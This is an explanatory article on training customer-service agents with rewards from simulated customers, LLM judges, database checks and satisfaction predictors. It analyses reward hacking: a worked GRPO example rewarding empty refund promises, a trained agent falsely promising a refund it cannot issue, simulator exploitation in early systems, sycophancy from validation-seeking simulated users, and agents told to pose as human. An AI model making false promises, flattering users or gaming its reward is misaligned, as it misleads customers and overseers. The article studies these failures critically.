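# Simulated users and customer models as reward sources for conversational agents

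## How a simulated customer produces a reward

A user simulator is a language model that writes the user's turns in a conversation with an agent. Companies and researchers use them to train conversational agents that handle refunds, bookings and technical faults. The agent practises on the simulated customer and receives a numerical score (the reward) at the end of each conversation. Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Some developers take the score from a satisfaction predictor, a model that estimates how satisfied or engaged a real user would be. Either way, the reward is a forecast, because it is assigned when the chat ends, before anyone knows the outcome for a real person.

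Developers settle for forecasts partly because an agent would need too much practice on real customers. Reinforcement learning works by trial and error, and an untrained agent makes many errors. Li, Lipton and colleagues (2016), in *A User Simulator for Task-Completion Dialogues*, judged learning from scratch with real users impractical because the method needs so many conversations.

The other difficulty is that the outcome is often known only later. A customer who asks for a refund finds out days later whether the money arrived. One whose phone loses its connection again the next week may call back, change provider or do nothing the company notices. Even immediate reactions are scarce. Liang, Takanobu and colleagues (2021), in *Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service*, worked with records from a commercial shopping service and could obtain ratings only for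 whole sessions, because asking customers to rate every turn would annoy them.

### One training conversation

In *MUA-RL*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained service agents at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, using a loop with all the usual parts. The agents were Qwen3 language models of three sizes, from 8 to 32 billion parameters, first trained to imitate about 2,000 synthetic conversations. The practice tasks came from *τ-bench*, a benchmark of 115 retail and 50 airline requests. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built it for testing rather than training at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents.

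The simulator starts each conversation with an instruction that describes who the customer is and what they want. The agent never sees this instruction. In one retail task, the customer is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If only the return or only the exchange is possible, Mei prefers whichever saves more money, but wants to know both amounts. The instruction also describes Mei as in debt, sad and "very brief".

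In Meituan's loop, GPT-4o, a general chat model from OpenAI, plays the customer. It is a role-playing simulator, meaning it works from instructions alone, whereas a fine-tuned simulator is trained further on real users' messages. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the simulator as a probability distribution, P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ). The customer's next message is uₜ, the conversation so far is Cₜ₋₁, and Ψ is the simulator's information about the customer, which in Meituan's loop is the instruction.

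The agent and the simulated customer then take turns. On its turn, the agent can write to the customer or call a tool, a program that looks up an order or changes a record, and it may call several tools before it writes. The simulated customer receives only the messages, so when it reads "your return is on its way", it cannot check whether the agent filed the return.

The conversation ends when the simulator outputs a stop marker or, in Meituan's loop, after 30 turns. A scoring rule then gives a reward of 1 if the task was completed and 0 otherwise.

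A rollout is one complete practice conversation. Zhao and colleagues generated eight rollouts for every task. The rollouts differ because the models choose their words partly at random. A reinforcement learning method called GRPO compares the eight scores and adjusts the agent's policy, its learned way of choosing the next message or action. The adjustment makes what the agent did in the better rollouts more likely and what it did in the worse ones less likely. The calculation leaves out the customer's messages and the tools' outputs, so the agent does not learn to write the customer's lines. Training made 25 passes over 165 tasks, which comes to about 33,000 conversations, all with simulated customers.

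### Four sources of the score

The simplest way to get a reward is to ask the model that played the customer to rate the service after the last turn. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) uses a questionnaire of this kind, which people or simulated users complete after the conversation. The simulator has access to the customer's hidden goal throughout the conversation, and its rating can reflect rudeness or tedium as well as failure. But the rating can be badly wrong about anything that happened outside the chat.

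A developer can instead use an LLM judge, a language model that grades the conversation against written criteria without taking part in it. If the developer gives the judge the customer's hidden goal, it can compare what the customer wanted with what the agent did, even where the simulated customer forgot to insist. If the developer also supplies the tool calls, the judge can check whether the agent took the actions it promised. The grade still depends on how the judge interprets the text and on how well the criteria are written.

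A database check compares the final state of the company's records with the state the task called for, instead of judging the quality of the conversation. Yao and colleagues wrote each instruction so that only one final state could be correct, and ran every retail task more than 40 times with a GPT-4 Turbo agent to find ambiguous ones. Their reward is 1 if the final database is identical to the correct one and the agent's messages contain all the information the task requires, and 0 otherwise. For Mei Davis, the only change to the records must be the return of the water bottle, and the messages must include the two possible savings, 54.04 and 41.64. According to *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a plain text match determines whether the messages contain the required information.

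This reward is quick to compute and hard to raise through flattery, but a score of 1 does not guarantee good service. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent could break the shop's rules by filing the return without asking for confirmation and still pass. For training, Zhao and colleagues weakened the check further by dropping the information requirement, which they found kept the agent from learning correct tool use. An agent that returned Mei's bottle but never mentioned the savings would then earn full reward. Zhao and colleagues argue correctly that rewarding only the final result prevents the agent from collecting points for well-formatted tool calls, but it also leaves the agent's conversation with the customer unscored.

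In τ-bench the customer can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has 30 tools for operating a mock phone. The agent may ask the customer to switch off airplane mode, for example, and the customer then has to do it. Each task combines small faults from a library. For every fault, the designers wrote a function that creates it, a function that repairs it, and an assertion that tests the final state, such as whether service is connected. The assertions alone determine success in this domain. Combining the faults gives 2,285 tasks, from which the designers kept a balanced set of 114. Agents did about 20 percentage points worse when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled all the tools themselves.

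The phone also constrains the simulated customer, because what the customer can truthfully report depends on the phone's actual state. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 16% of telecom conversations and task-critical errors in 6%, compared with 40% and 12% in τ-bench's retail domain. A critical error can cause an agent to fail when it did nothing wrong, or to pass despite a mistake.

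τ²-bench has other criteria for tasks that need them. One is a condition written in ordinary language, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue." This is close to what an LLM judge with knowledge of the task would assess. For the retail and airline tasks, *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) tracks the database and information conditions as separate rates, so a reader can tell an agent that acts wrongly from one that explains too little.

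The satisfaction predictor is the only one of the four that learns from real customers' reactions. Liang and colleagues trained theirs on 1,294 sessions, 840 with a satisfied customer and 454 with a dissatisfied one. Training gave the model one session of each kind and rewarded it for scoring the satisfied customer's higher. Given whole conversations, it ranked such pairs correctly about 86% of the time. Liang and colleagues trace the idea to PARADISE, a 1997 framework that estimated satisfaction from task success and the dialogue's efficiency and quality.

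Liang and colleagues wanted to send the unhappiest customers to human staff first, and they left retraining the service agent for later work. The two uses require different things of a predictor. When the researchers removed the text of the conversation from the predictor's inputs, its accuracy on pairs fell to about 83%. Removing the customer's intent (the type of request) instead lowered it to 78%. A predictor that relies on the type of request can be very good at finding unhappy customers but give an agent little to learn from, because the agent cannot choose what people ask for. Training also changes the agent, so the predictor then has to score conversations unlike those it learned from.

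### The evaluation gap and the behaviour gap

A simulated reward can mislead through the customer's conduct or through the scoring, and a little notation keeps the two apart. Let J(U,R) be the average reward that a policy earns when it talks with users U and a scoring rule R grades the result. Take U to be the real customers and R to be what the conversation was eventually worth to them, including whatever happened after it ended. A hat marks the simulated version of each, so Û is the user simulator and R̂ is the score available in training. Training raises J(Û,R̂). The company wants a high J(U,R). Adding and subtracting J(U,R̂) splits the difference:

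J(U,R) − J(Û,R̂) = [J(U,R) − J(U,R̂)] + [J(U,R̂) − J(Û,R̂)]

The first bracket changes only the scoring, so it measures the evaluation gap, which is the difference between the score a conversation receives and its worth to the real user. The second changes only the users and measures how the behaviour gap affects the score. The behaviour gap is the difference between what simulated and real users say and do.

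Researchers can obtain the middle quantity, J(U,R̂), by replacing the simulator with people and keeping everything else the same. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* does this to compare simulated with human customers on the 165 τ-bench tasks. This isolates the behaviour gap but cannot reveal faults in the scoring rule, because the experiment applies the same rule to both groups. Later audits did find faults in τ-bench's tasks and rewards. Measuring the evaluation gap requires finding out what happened to the customers afterwards.

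The brackets can have opposite signs and cancel, so a total near zero is weak evidence that either one is small. Both also depend on the policy. A scoring rule that rates every conversation one point too high has a large evaluation gap but does no harm in training, because it doesn't change the order of the agent's options. A gap does harm when it is larger for some behaviours than for others, because training then moves the policy towards the behaviours that the simulated score overrates.

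### A half-point bias at full strength

GRPO makes this sharper. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method for mathematics problems, and its central quantity is the advantage, which states how much better or worse a rollout did than the others from the same starting point:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Every token (word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote in the rollout gets the same advantage, so training pushes the probabilities of a polite greeting and a false statement about a refund in the same direction.

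In a hypothetical case, an agent handles the same refund request four times. In two rollouts it warmly promises the refund but files nothing. In the other two it asks for the order number, files the refund and explains that the money will arrive in five days. The simulated customer is given only the chat and scores the warm promise slightly higher. Real customers rate the service some weeks later, when they know whether they got the refund.

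| Reply | Simulator's rating | Advantage | Later real rating | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises the refund, files nothing (two rollouts) | 4.5 | +1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Files the refund (two rollouts) | 4.0 | −1 | 4.2 | +1 |

The simulator's four ratings have a mean of 4.25, and each lies 0.25 from it. The standard deviation is therefore also 0.25, and dividing by it gives +1 for the empty promise and −1 for the filed refund. The real customers' ratings have a mean of 2.85 and a standard deviation of 1.35, so the same calculation gives −1 for the promise and +1 for the refund. The simulator rated the promise half a point higher than the refund, while real customers rated the refund 2.7 points higher, but the division makes these differences equal in size. The training run uses only the simulator's ratings, so it rewards the empty promise.

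The advantages would be the same even with a smaller bias. If the simulator rated the promises 4.05 and the filed refunds 4.0, they would still be +1 and −1, apart from a small constant that many implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Some programs use the sample formula for the standard deviation, which would give about ±0.87, and *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the factors that affect the estimate. In practice, ratings also vary for reasons unrelated to the refund, which increases the standard deviation and reduces the effect of a small bias, so this example shows the worst case.

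The same arithmetic applies to rewards of 0 and 1. With eight rollouts and a single success, the success gets an advantage of +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38, while an even split gives +1 and −1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the formula produces its largest advantages when nearly all rollouts get the same score. If a database check mistakenly passed one rollout in a group that otherwise failed, that rollout would therefore get more than two and a half times the advantage of a success in an evenly split group. If all eight rollouts receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

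*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that subtracts the mean but omits the division. In the refund case, the simulator's advantages would then be +0.25 and −0.25, compared with −1.35 and +1.35 under the real ratings. The agent would still learn to make empty promises, but more slowly. The variant's published tests used mathematics problems whose answers a program can verify, so they do not establish how much it helps when the score is biased.

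An agent that always makes the empty promise has a simulated reward of 4.5 and a real reward of 1.5, a difference of −3.0. If real customers behave in the chat as the simulator does, the whole difference is evaluation gap. If real customers instead ask for a reference number that the agent can't give, and the same scoring rule would rate those chats at 3.5, the behaviour gap is −1.0 and the evaluation gap is −2.0. For an agent that always files the refund, the total difference is only +0.2.

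### Simulators before language models

Researchers trained dialogue systems on simulated users long before chat models existed. The early simulators were statistical and worked with abstract intentions. For example, they represented "I want to go to London" as an act of providing information, with London as the destination city. The simplest simulator, a bigram model from 1997, chose the user's next act based only on the system's last one, using probabilities estimated from counts in recorded dialogues. Over the next few years, researchers added rules about how conversations normally run, and then explicit goals and a memory, so that a simulated traveller would not change destination halfway through.

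In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies* (2005), Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues at Cambridge University tested policies on simulators other than the ones used to train them. They fitted three simulators to 697 recorded dialogues from travel-booking systems and trained a flight-booking policy on each. They scored each policy by how many of four details (origin, destination, date and time) it obtained and confirmed, minus a point for every system action. The policy trained on the bigram simulator scored 129.9 on that simulator, above the 108.2 of the best handwritten system, but 62.9 on the most elaborate of the three simulators.

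The cause was a quirk of the bigram model. The policy had learned to mention a detail without asking anything and wait for a reaction. The bigram model replied because users in its training data had always said something at that point. The better simulators usually stayed silent, as a person might on hearing a correct detail repeated, so the dialogue stalled and the penalty grew. Policies trained on the better simulators also did well on the bigram model.

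This was an early cross-simulator test, in which a policy is tested on a simulator that was not used to train it. It exposed simulator hacking, in which a policy earns reward by exploiting a simulator's quirks without providing better service. But testing on another simulator reveals only faults that the two simulators do not share, and this test missed a shared one. All three policies opened by asking for all four details at once, whereas the hand-written systems requested between 24% and 43% of the missing details at a time. Schatzmann and colleagues expected real callers to misunderstand or hang up, but none of the simulators represented that reluctance.

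The Cambridge group's next simulator produced a policy that worked better with people. In *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System*, Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues gave each simulated user a goal, such as finding a central bar that serves beer, and a stack of things still to say. When the system asked a question, a new item went on top of the stack, and when it misunderstood, a correction did. The researchers set the simulator's probabilities by hand. The system trained on up to 60,000 simulated dialogues, earning 20 points for success and losing one per turn. Forty people then held 160 conversations with the trained system, and 145 (90.6%) ended with a correct recommendation, even though the speech recogniser got nearly 30% of the words wrong. The trial showed that a policy trained in simulation could serve people well, but it included no other system for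 comparison.

Li and colleagues applied the agenda-based design to cinema tickets in 2016. Their scoring rule had a small gap, since it counted a conversation as a failure when no showing met the customer's wishes and the agent correctly said so. They regarded hand-written rules as a safer basis for a simulator than learning from data. They warned that an agent could easily find "errors or loopholes" in a learned simulator and make failed dialogues look successful, leaving the policy's measured quality "misleadingly high".

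Language models have since made learned simulators the easy choice. Ni and colleagues observe that a developer can now get a simulated user for almost any task by writing a prompt, whereas earlier simulators needed large amounts of user data and fitted one application. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats simulated users as a kind of text world model, which predicts in words what will follow an agent's action. In its survey of how developers gather training data for such models, the cheaper methods are also further from reality. A prompted chat model is one of the cheaper options because it needs no recorded conversations from the customers it simulates.

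## A food-delivery agent rewarded with a simulated customer's satisfaction score

Recorded conversations can still improve a role-playing simulator by supplying the characters it plays. Researchers at Meituan used food-delivery complaints this way to build InteractCS-RL, a training system they published in February 2026 in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*. The company's earlier loop rewarded agents for leaving the database in the right state. In InteractCS-RL, the main part of the reward is a satisfaction score that the simulated customer gives when the chat ends.

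The customers complain about late, cold, damaged or missing food. On each turn the agent writes a message and chooses whether to continue the conversation or issue a voucher, which it may do only once per conversation. It is instructed not to promise a refund, a redelivery or a later call, because it cannot arrange any of them. It is also instructed to pose as a human employee.

### Customers drawn from complaint logs

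The researchers had a language model extract 43 character profiles from anonymised service logs. Each profile covers four traits: communication style (how wordy and polite the customer is), information disclosure (how readily they supply details), problem-solving style (how patient they are with procedure and how willing to compromise), and affective style (how easily they get upset). The customer also has a cooperativeness score from 1 (hostile, makes threats) to 5 (patient, volunteers details).

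Each customer also has a separate label for what they want. Some will accept only a full refund. Others prefer a refund but will negotiate, or will take any kind of compensation if the amount is right. The rest mainly want the company to acknowledge the complaint. A program then adds a random order, with a food problem, a price between $5 and $50 and a complaint history. The agent can see details of the order but not the customer's profile or demand.

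The tests have an easy and a hard setting, which differ much more in what customers demand than in how cooperative they are. Average cooperativeness, calculated from the published proportions, is 3.1 in the easy setting and 2.95 in the hard one. Customers in the easy setting want acknowledgement or any compensation, whereas most in the hard setting insist on a refund, which the agent has no power to give.

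During training, Alibaba's general chat model Qwen2.5-32B plays the customers. After each message from the agent, the model returns the customer's reply, a satisfaction rating and a signal for whether the conversation is over, with a reason such as "satisfied" or "frustrated".

The simulator also generates the customer's evidence. In one published conversation, the agent asks for a photo of a cold crepe, and the customer replies with a bracketed description of a flat crepe with no visible steam. The agent accepts this as proof and later issues a voucher. A deployed agent would have to judge an actual picture, which might be blurred or misleading.

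### Three parts of the reward

Each of the agent's turns receives its own reward:

turn reward = closing satisfaction + conduct score for the turn − λ × voucher

The last term is 1 if the agent issued a voucher on that turn and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the penalty. The program then normalises these rewards as GRPO does, but across turns. Training can therefore encourage one message and discourage another in the same conversation.

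The closing satisfaction is the same for every turn. The conduct score comes from an LLM judge, again Qwen2.5-32B. The judge scores each turn 0, 0.5 or 1 on four criteria, each with a weight of 0.25: whether the message suits the customer's character, whether it suits the stage of the conversation, whether it is brief and free of false promises, and whether it follows business rules such as gathering evidence before offering a voucher.

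### How the voucher penalty adjusts itself

The researchers wanted the agent to issue vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations. They wrote this as a constrained problem: maximise the average reward J_R while keeping the average voucher cost J_C at or below 0.30. A standard method, the Lagrange multiplier, turns the limit into a price by maximising

J_R − λ(J_C − 0.30)

The difficulty is in choosing λ. If it is too low, the agent overspends, and if it is too high, the agent withholds vouchers from customers who ought to get one. InteractCS-RL adjusts λ during training with a PID controller, a device that engineers also use to hold an oven at a set temperature. After each batch of conversations, the controller computes the error e, which is the voucher rate minus 0.30, and updates the penalty:

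new λ = old λ + K_P × e + K_I × (sum of all errors so far) + K_D × (change in e)

The first adjustment responds to the latest overspending, the second corrects persistent overspending, and the third dampens swings. The constants K set the strength of each adjustment, and λ stays between 0 and 5. The table shows a hypothetical run that starts at λ = 0, with K_P = 0.2, K_I = 0.07 and K_D = 0.

| Batch | Voucher rate | Error | Sum of errors | Change in λ | New λ |
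|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | +0.40 | 0.40 | +0.108 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 55% | +0.25 | 0.65 | +0.096 | 0.204 |
| 3 | 40% | +0.10 | 0.75 | +0.073 | 0.276 |
| 4 | 25% | −0.05 | 0.70 | +0.039 | 0.315 |

In the fourth batch the rate is below the limit, but λ still rises because of the earlier overspending. Suppose the program divides the rating by five to scale satisfaction. A voucher that raises the closing rating by one point then adds 0.2 to the reward, which is no longer enough to offset a penalty of 0.315. A voucher that raises it by two points adds 0.4, which still exceeds the penalty. The agent therefore has a reason to save vouchers for the customers whose ratings they raise most.

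In the published training curves, voucher use fell during the first 40 steps, then climbed again and settled near 28%. The researchers also tried a limit of 20%. Voucher use climbed back to that limit around step 60, and the controller raised the penalty sharply a second time.

### Results with simulated customers

The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. For comparison, the researchers also trained the same models to imitate about 2,000 good service conversations and tested larger models that had only written instructions. LongCat-Flash is Meituan's own large model.

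| Agent | Satisfaction, hard | Vouchers, hard | Satisfaction, easy | Vouchers, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.91 | 70.0% | 2.12 | 70.4% |
| LongCat-Flash | 2.18 | 93.3% | 2.32 | 93.3% |
| 7B, imitation | 2.00 | 41.7% | 2.16 | 42.9% |
| 7B, InteractCS-RL | 2.74 | 30.8% | 2.82 | 34.6% |
| 14B, imitation | 2.15 | 45.0% | 2.13 | 44.6% |
| 14B, InteractCS-RL | 3.05 | 27.5% | 3.21 | 28.7% |

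In the hard setting, the 14B agent scored 0.9 points higher than its imitation-trained counterpart, far more than the variation of about 0.1 between test runs. The 14B agent also issued fewer vouchers. The 7B agent went slightly over the limit in the hard setting and clearly over it in the easy one. The controller works only during training, where it holds down average spending across the training customers. It cannot stop the finished agent from spending more when a larger share of customers will accept a voucher.

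The trained agents also had a dialogue completion rate of 100%, against 83.8% for GPT-4.1. An appendix defines completion as using the required output format and issuing no more than one voucher, so the rate does not measure how many complaints the agents resolved. A test on τ²-bench is more informative because success there depends on the state of the database and the information given to the customer. The 14B agent completed 28% of the airline tasks, compared with 20% after imitation training, so some of what it learned helped on tasks where pleasing the customer was not enough.

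The researchers also trained versions of the 7B agent with parts of the reward missing. Without the penalty, the voucher rate in the hard setting was 38.8%, compared with 30.8% for the full system. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* attributes the 38.8% to the agent maximising satisfaction by giving out too much compensation. A fixed penalty brought the voucher rate down to 24.6%, but satisfaction fell to 2.52.

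The figures support this only in part. Satisfaction was 2.60 without the penalty and 2.74 with it, so the extra vouchers did not raise satisfaction overall. The imitation-trained agent already issued vouchers in 41.7% of conversations, and a version trained on the conduct score alone did so in 41.2%. Rewarding satisfaction therefore did not raise voucher use above those levels. LongCat-Flash gave vouchers to nearly everyone but scored only 2.18, probably because most customers in the hard setting wanted refunds.

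The training curves are better evidence that vouchers raised the reward, because the agents went back to offering them when the penalty eased. Some of the simulated customers also have profiles that make them content with any compensation. Their satisfaction score doesn't include what the voucher costs Meituan, so the designers had to add that cost to the reward by hand.

### Promises carry no penalty

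The program can count vouchers because the agent has to select a labelled action to issue one. Promises are ordinary text, so they don't add to the voucher count.

In another published conversation, a customer complains to the trained 7B agent about dry food and a strange-tasting egg curry, demands a refund and refuses to send photos. The agent offers a voucher and asks again for a photo, then gives in and writes, "For now, I will proceed with your refund request," although it has no means of doing so. The customer answers, "Fine. Just do it quickly." The agent promises to start the refund immediately, and the conversation ends without a voucher penalty.

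The simulated customer rated this service 2 out of 5. A separate LLM judge, used only for testing, gave the agent's logic 12 points out of 12, although its rubric withholds a point for refund promises. The researchers even praise the agent for avoiding an unauthorised refund. In a similar conversation, the imitation-trained 14B agent truthfully told a customer that it could not provide a refund, and scored 1 out of 5 for satisfaction and 8 out of 12 for logic. The comparison is loose because that agent also repeated itself and served a different customer, but the agent that made the false promise scored higher on both measures. A real customer would have discovered within days that no money was coming.

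The conduct score is supposed to prevent false promises, and sometimes it does. In a sample of its grading, the training judge gave zero on all four criteria to a message promising a refund. But it gave full marks for general quality to an agent that promised to update the customer once the food left the restaurant, although the agent cannot contact customers later. Even when the judge catches a false promise, the penalty may be too small. If the judge marks the promise down on only one criterion, the turn loses 0.25, but a promise that raises the closing rating by two points gains 0.4, because ratings are divided by five. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* does not report the number of false promises, so it is unclear whether training made them more common.

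Experiments with an older system show more directly how rewarding an agent for a simulated user's mood can teach it something its designers did not want. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model at the Chinese company Tencent to comfort people in distress. The simulated user keeps an emotion score from 0 to 100, and the reward is the final score divided by 100. About a quarter of the simulated users have a hidden goal of being told they did nothing wrong.

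Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, varied the share of validation-seeking users in training from 0 to 50%. They tested the resulting agents on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on who was at fault. Readers had blamed the poster in half of these posts. Before training, the model told about 34% of the blamed posters that they were not in the wrong. Training without validation-seeking users barely changed this rate, but each 10-percentage-point increase in their share raised it by 3 to 4 points.

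The agent could not see which users wanted validation, so it became more lenient with all of them. It still distinguished posters who were at fault from those who were not, but endorsed both more often. Asking for honesty made little difference. Endorsement of at-fault posters rose by 11 points when they asked to be told if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request. Standard tests of flattery and empathy did not detect the change.

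Zhang and colleagues tried to remedy this by having a separate model, instead of the simulated user, rate the whole conversation without seeing the user's private wish or emotion score. Among at-fault posters who asked for honesty, the difference between training with 50% and with 0% validation-seekers fell only from 17 points to 13. The rating model still read the user's pleased or displeased replies, so the preference for validation probably still influenced the reward through them.

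The same could happen in customer service. If most simulated customers insist on refunds, training rewards the agent for whatever calms them, and an LLM judge that reads their replies may also give that behaviour a high score.

### Who scored satisfaction in the tests

No real customer took part in the tests of InteractCS-RL. The satisfaction scores came directly from the user simulator, as in training, but the researchers replaced the model behind it, Qwen2.5-32B, with DeepSeek-V3.2, which played 80 customers in each of three test runs. The 14B agent's score of 3.05 therefore cannot be due only to quirks of Qwen2.5-32B. Wang and colleagues' test controlled less well for such quirks, because the same model, DeepSeek-V3, played the users in both training and testing. Their agent's score rose from 13.3 to 79.2. When they instructed the model to play more demanding and reserved users, the agent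 scored 59.6, though most agents would probably score lower with such users.

The two simulators could still share weaknesses. Both used the same profile bank and rated the agent before any refund could have arrived, so a false promise of a refund could raise either one's rating. The logs gave the simulated customers some realistic habits, but nobody checked whether real customers would reply to the agent or rate it in the same way.

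Another problem is that four of the 28 points for communication in the test judge's rubric depend on the agent concealing that it is an AI, which a customer might well hold against the agent.

In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) measured how closely simulators' ratings follow people's, using 909 conversations in which people had worked with an assistant on mathematics or a document and then rated it. Role-playing simulators of three sizes reached rank correlations of 0.24 to 0.34, where 1 would mean that the simulator ranked the conversations in the same order as people did and 0 would mean no relation. Fine-tuned simulators that also learned to produce ratings reached 0.38 to 0.40. The role-playing simulator closest in size to Meituan's training simulator reached 0.34. Complaints about food are a different task, but these results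 give little reason to read 3.05 as a forecast of real customers' ratings.

Yet such ratings can train a better assistant. Naous and colleagues rewarded a small model with the fine-tuned simulator's ratings, and the share of task requirements it met rose from 28.8% to 41.4%. Using a separate LLM judge for the reward gave 41.1%, and training took more than twice the computation. A weak correlation can be enough, perhaps because random errors in the ratings partly cancel out over thousands of conversations, although errors that consistently favour one behaviour, such as promising refunds, do not.

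Meituan already measures satisfaction in its app, so it could find out how its customers respond. *Higher Satisfaction, Lower Cost* (LongCat Interaction Team, 2025) reports results for WOWService, a different Meituan system that serves real customers in the app. One live satisfaction measure fell by 27.53% and another rose by 25.51%, and the team counts both changes as gains. WOWService combines several agents and four stages of training, so its results are not evidence about InteractCS-RL.

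The ICML 2026 machine-learning conference published a lay summary with *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* that calls the simulator a "virtual practice gym" and mentions future agents for everyday business. The researchers acknowledge that real customers may behave in ways the simulator does not capture. In a live trial, they could count how many customers write again to ask about a refund the agent promised.

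## Simulated airline and retail customers compared with 451 real people

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, by Zhou, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, compares simulated customers with real people on τ-bench, the benchmark of retail and airline requests. The researchers recruited 451 people to play the customers in all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and then had 31 language models play the same customers. The agent (GPT-5.2) and the database check stayed the same throughout. Nobody made such a comparison for Meituan's simulated customers.

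The participants were crowd workers in the United States. Each read the customer's instruction beside a chat window, wrote to the agent until the task seemed finished, and then completed a questionnaire. A GPT-5 judge screened the results, and the researchers kept only conversations in which the participant had followed the instruction and answered carefully. In a trial on 51 conversations, the judge rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. The screening probably made the human sample tidier, because it removed the people who strayed furthest from their instructions.

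### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combined six scores into one number from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. Four of the scores describe the customer's messages: communication style, information (how much the customer gives away and when), clarification (questions, hedging and certainty) and reactions to errors. A program computes them from word lists and text patterns. For each feature it compares the simulator's average M with the human average H, using the Dice coefficient:

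Dice = 2 × min(M, H) ÷ (M + H) × 100

GPT-4o, for example, used a polite word such as "please", "thanks" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. The Dice score is 2 × 15.3 ÷ (49.0 + 15.3) × 100, or 47.6. Turns of three words or fewer made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns and 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 6.7. The score for communication style is the mean of eight such comparisons.

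The fifth score concerns the agent's success. The researchers sorted the tasks into five difficulty levels by how often the agent succeeded across all the simulators. At each level they took the absolute difference between its success rate with one simulator and with people, and then averaged these differences, weighted by the number of tasks. The result is the calibration error. Because the differences are absolute, a simulator that makes easy tasks too easy and hard tasks too hard gets no credit for being right on average. The sixth score measures how closely the simulator's questionnaire answers match people's. The index is the plain average:

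index = (style + information + clarification + reactions + 100 × (1 − calibration error) + ratings) ÷ 6

The table gives three of the 31 simulators. The top row applies the same measures between separate groups of participants.

| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Reactions | Agent success | Ratings | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
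| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the best index, 76.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote much less like a person, yet its score for agent success equals the score from comparing groups of people with each other. The index is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent will succeed. It is more useful for training, where the agent learns from the conversation itself.

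Stronger models did not reliably simulate customers more faithfully. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while its later Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. Four models that their developers had fine-tuned to simulate users or to sound human scored between 46.9 and 67.2.

### Easier customers

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of its conversations with people. It did better with most of the general chat models that simulated customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. For the most favourable simulator, the effect of the behaviour gap on the score, J(U,R̂) − J(Û,R̂) in the earlier notation, is −14.2 percentage points.

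In one retail task, GPT-4o gave more information per message than the human participant did. The customer wanted to return an air purifier, and the agent asked for a name and postcode. The participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and, when the agent asked which order it was, answered "I am not sure". GPT-4o gave the same details in full sentences, volunteered that it did not remember the order number, and later confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in a single message. The person needed eight turns, while GPT-4o needed three. Some simulators also gave more identifying details per turn. UserLM-8B, one of the fine-tuned models, produced 4.8 account names, order numbers and similar codes per turn, compared with 2.6 for people.

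Some simulators hedged too much and others too little. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its turns, twice the human rate of 7.3%. UserLM-8B did so in only 3.0% of its turns, and it used phrases such as "definitely" in 10.6%, compared with 1.0% for people.

When something went wrong, people complained more than GPT-4o did. In an airline task where the agent opened the wrong booking, the participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and in the meantime told the agent to add three bags to the one it had already opened. Across all tasks, GPT-4o proposed a different approach in 19.1% of its turns, compared with 8.4% for people. These rates come from matching words in all turns, not only those after a mistake, so they describe general behaviour more than responses to errors.

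Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for agents, but the agent succeeded less often with the four fine-tuned models than with people. They attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. The models' low scores on the index support that explanation and show that a simulator can make an agent's work harder without being more realistic.

### Lenient raters and a database check that people disagreed with

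To examine the scoring, the researchers had language models fill in the participants' questionnaire and compared the answers. They looked most closely at GPT-5.1, whose agreement with people was near the average.

GPT-5.1 rated the experience of dealing with the agent more favorably than people did. Its scores were 1.11 points higher (55% of the range) on a three-point question about whether the agent felt human, and 0.83 points higher on a five-point question about using the agent again. But it rated task completion slightly lower than people did, by 0.15 points. Part of the difference on human-likeness may come from the chat window, which showed participants the agent's intermediate reasoning and searches. Some participants found this wordy, and a shop would normally hide it.

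GPT-5.1's leniency would misdirect training only if it were uneven, for instance if GPT-5.1 were more generous to warm promises than to plain refusals. An average over a single agent's conversations cannot show whether the leniency is uneven.

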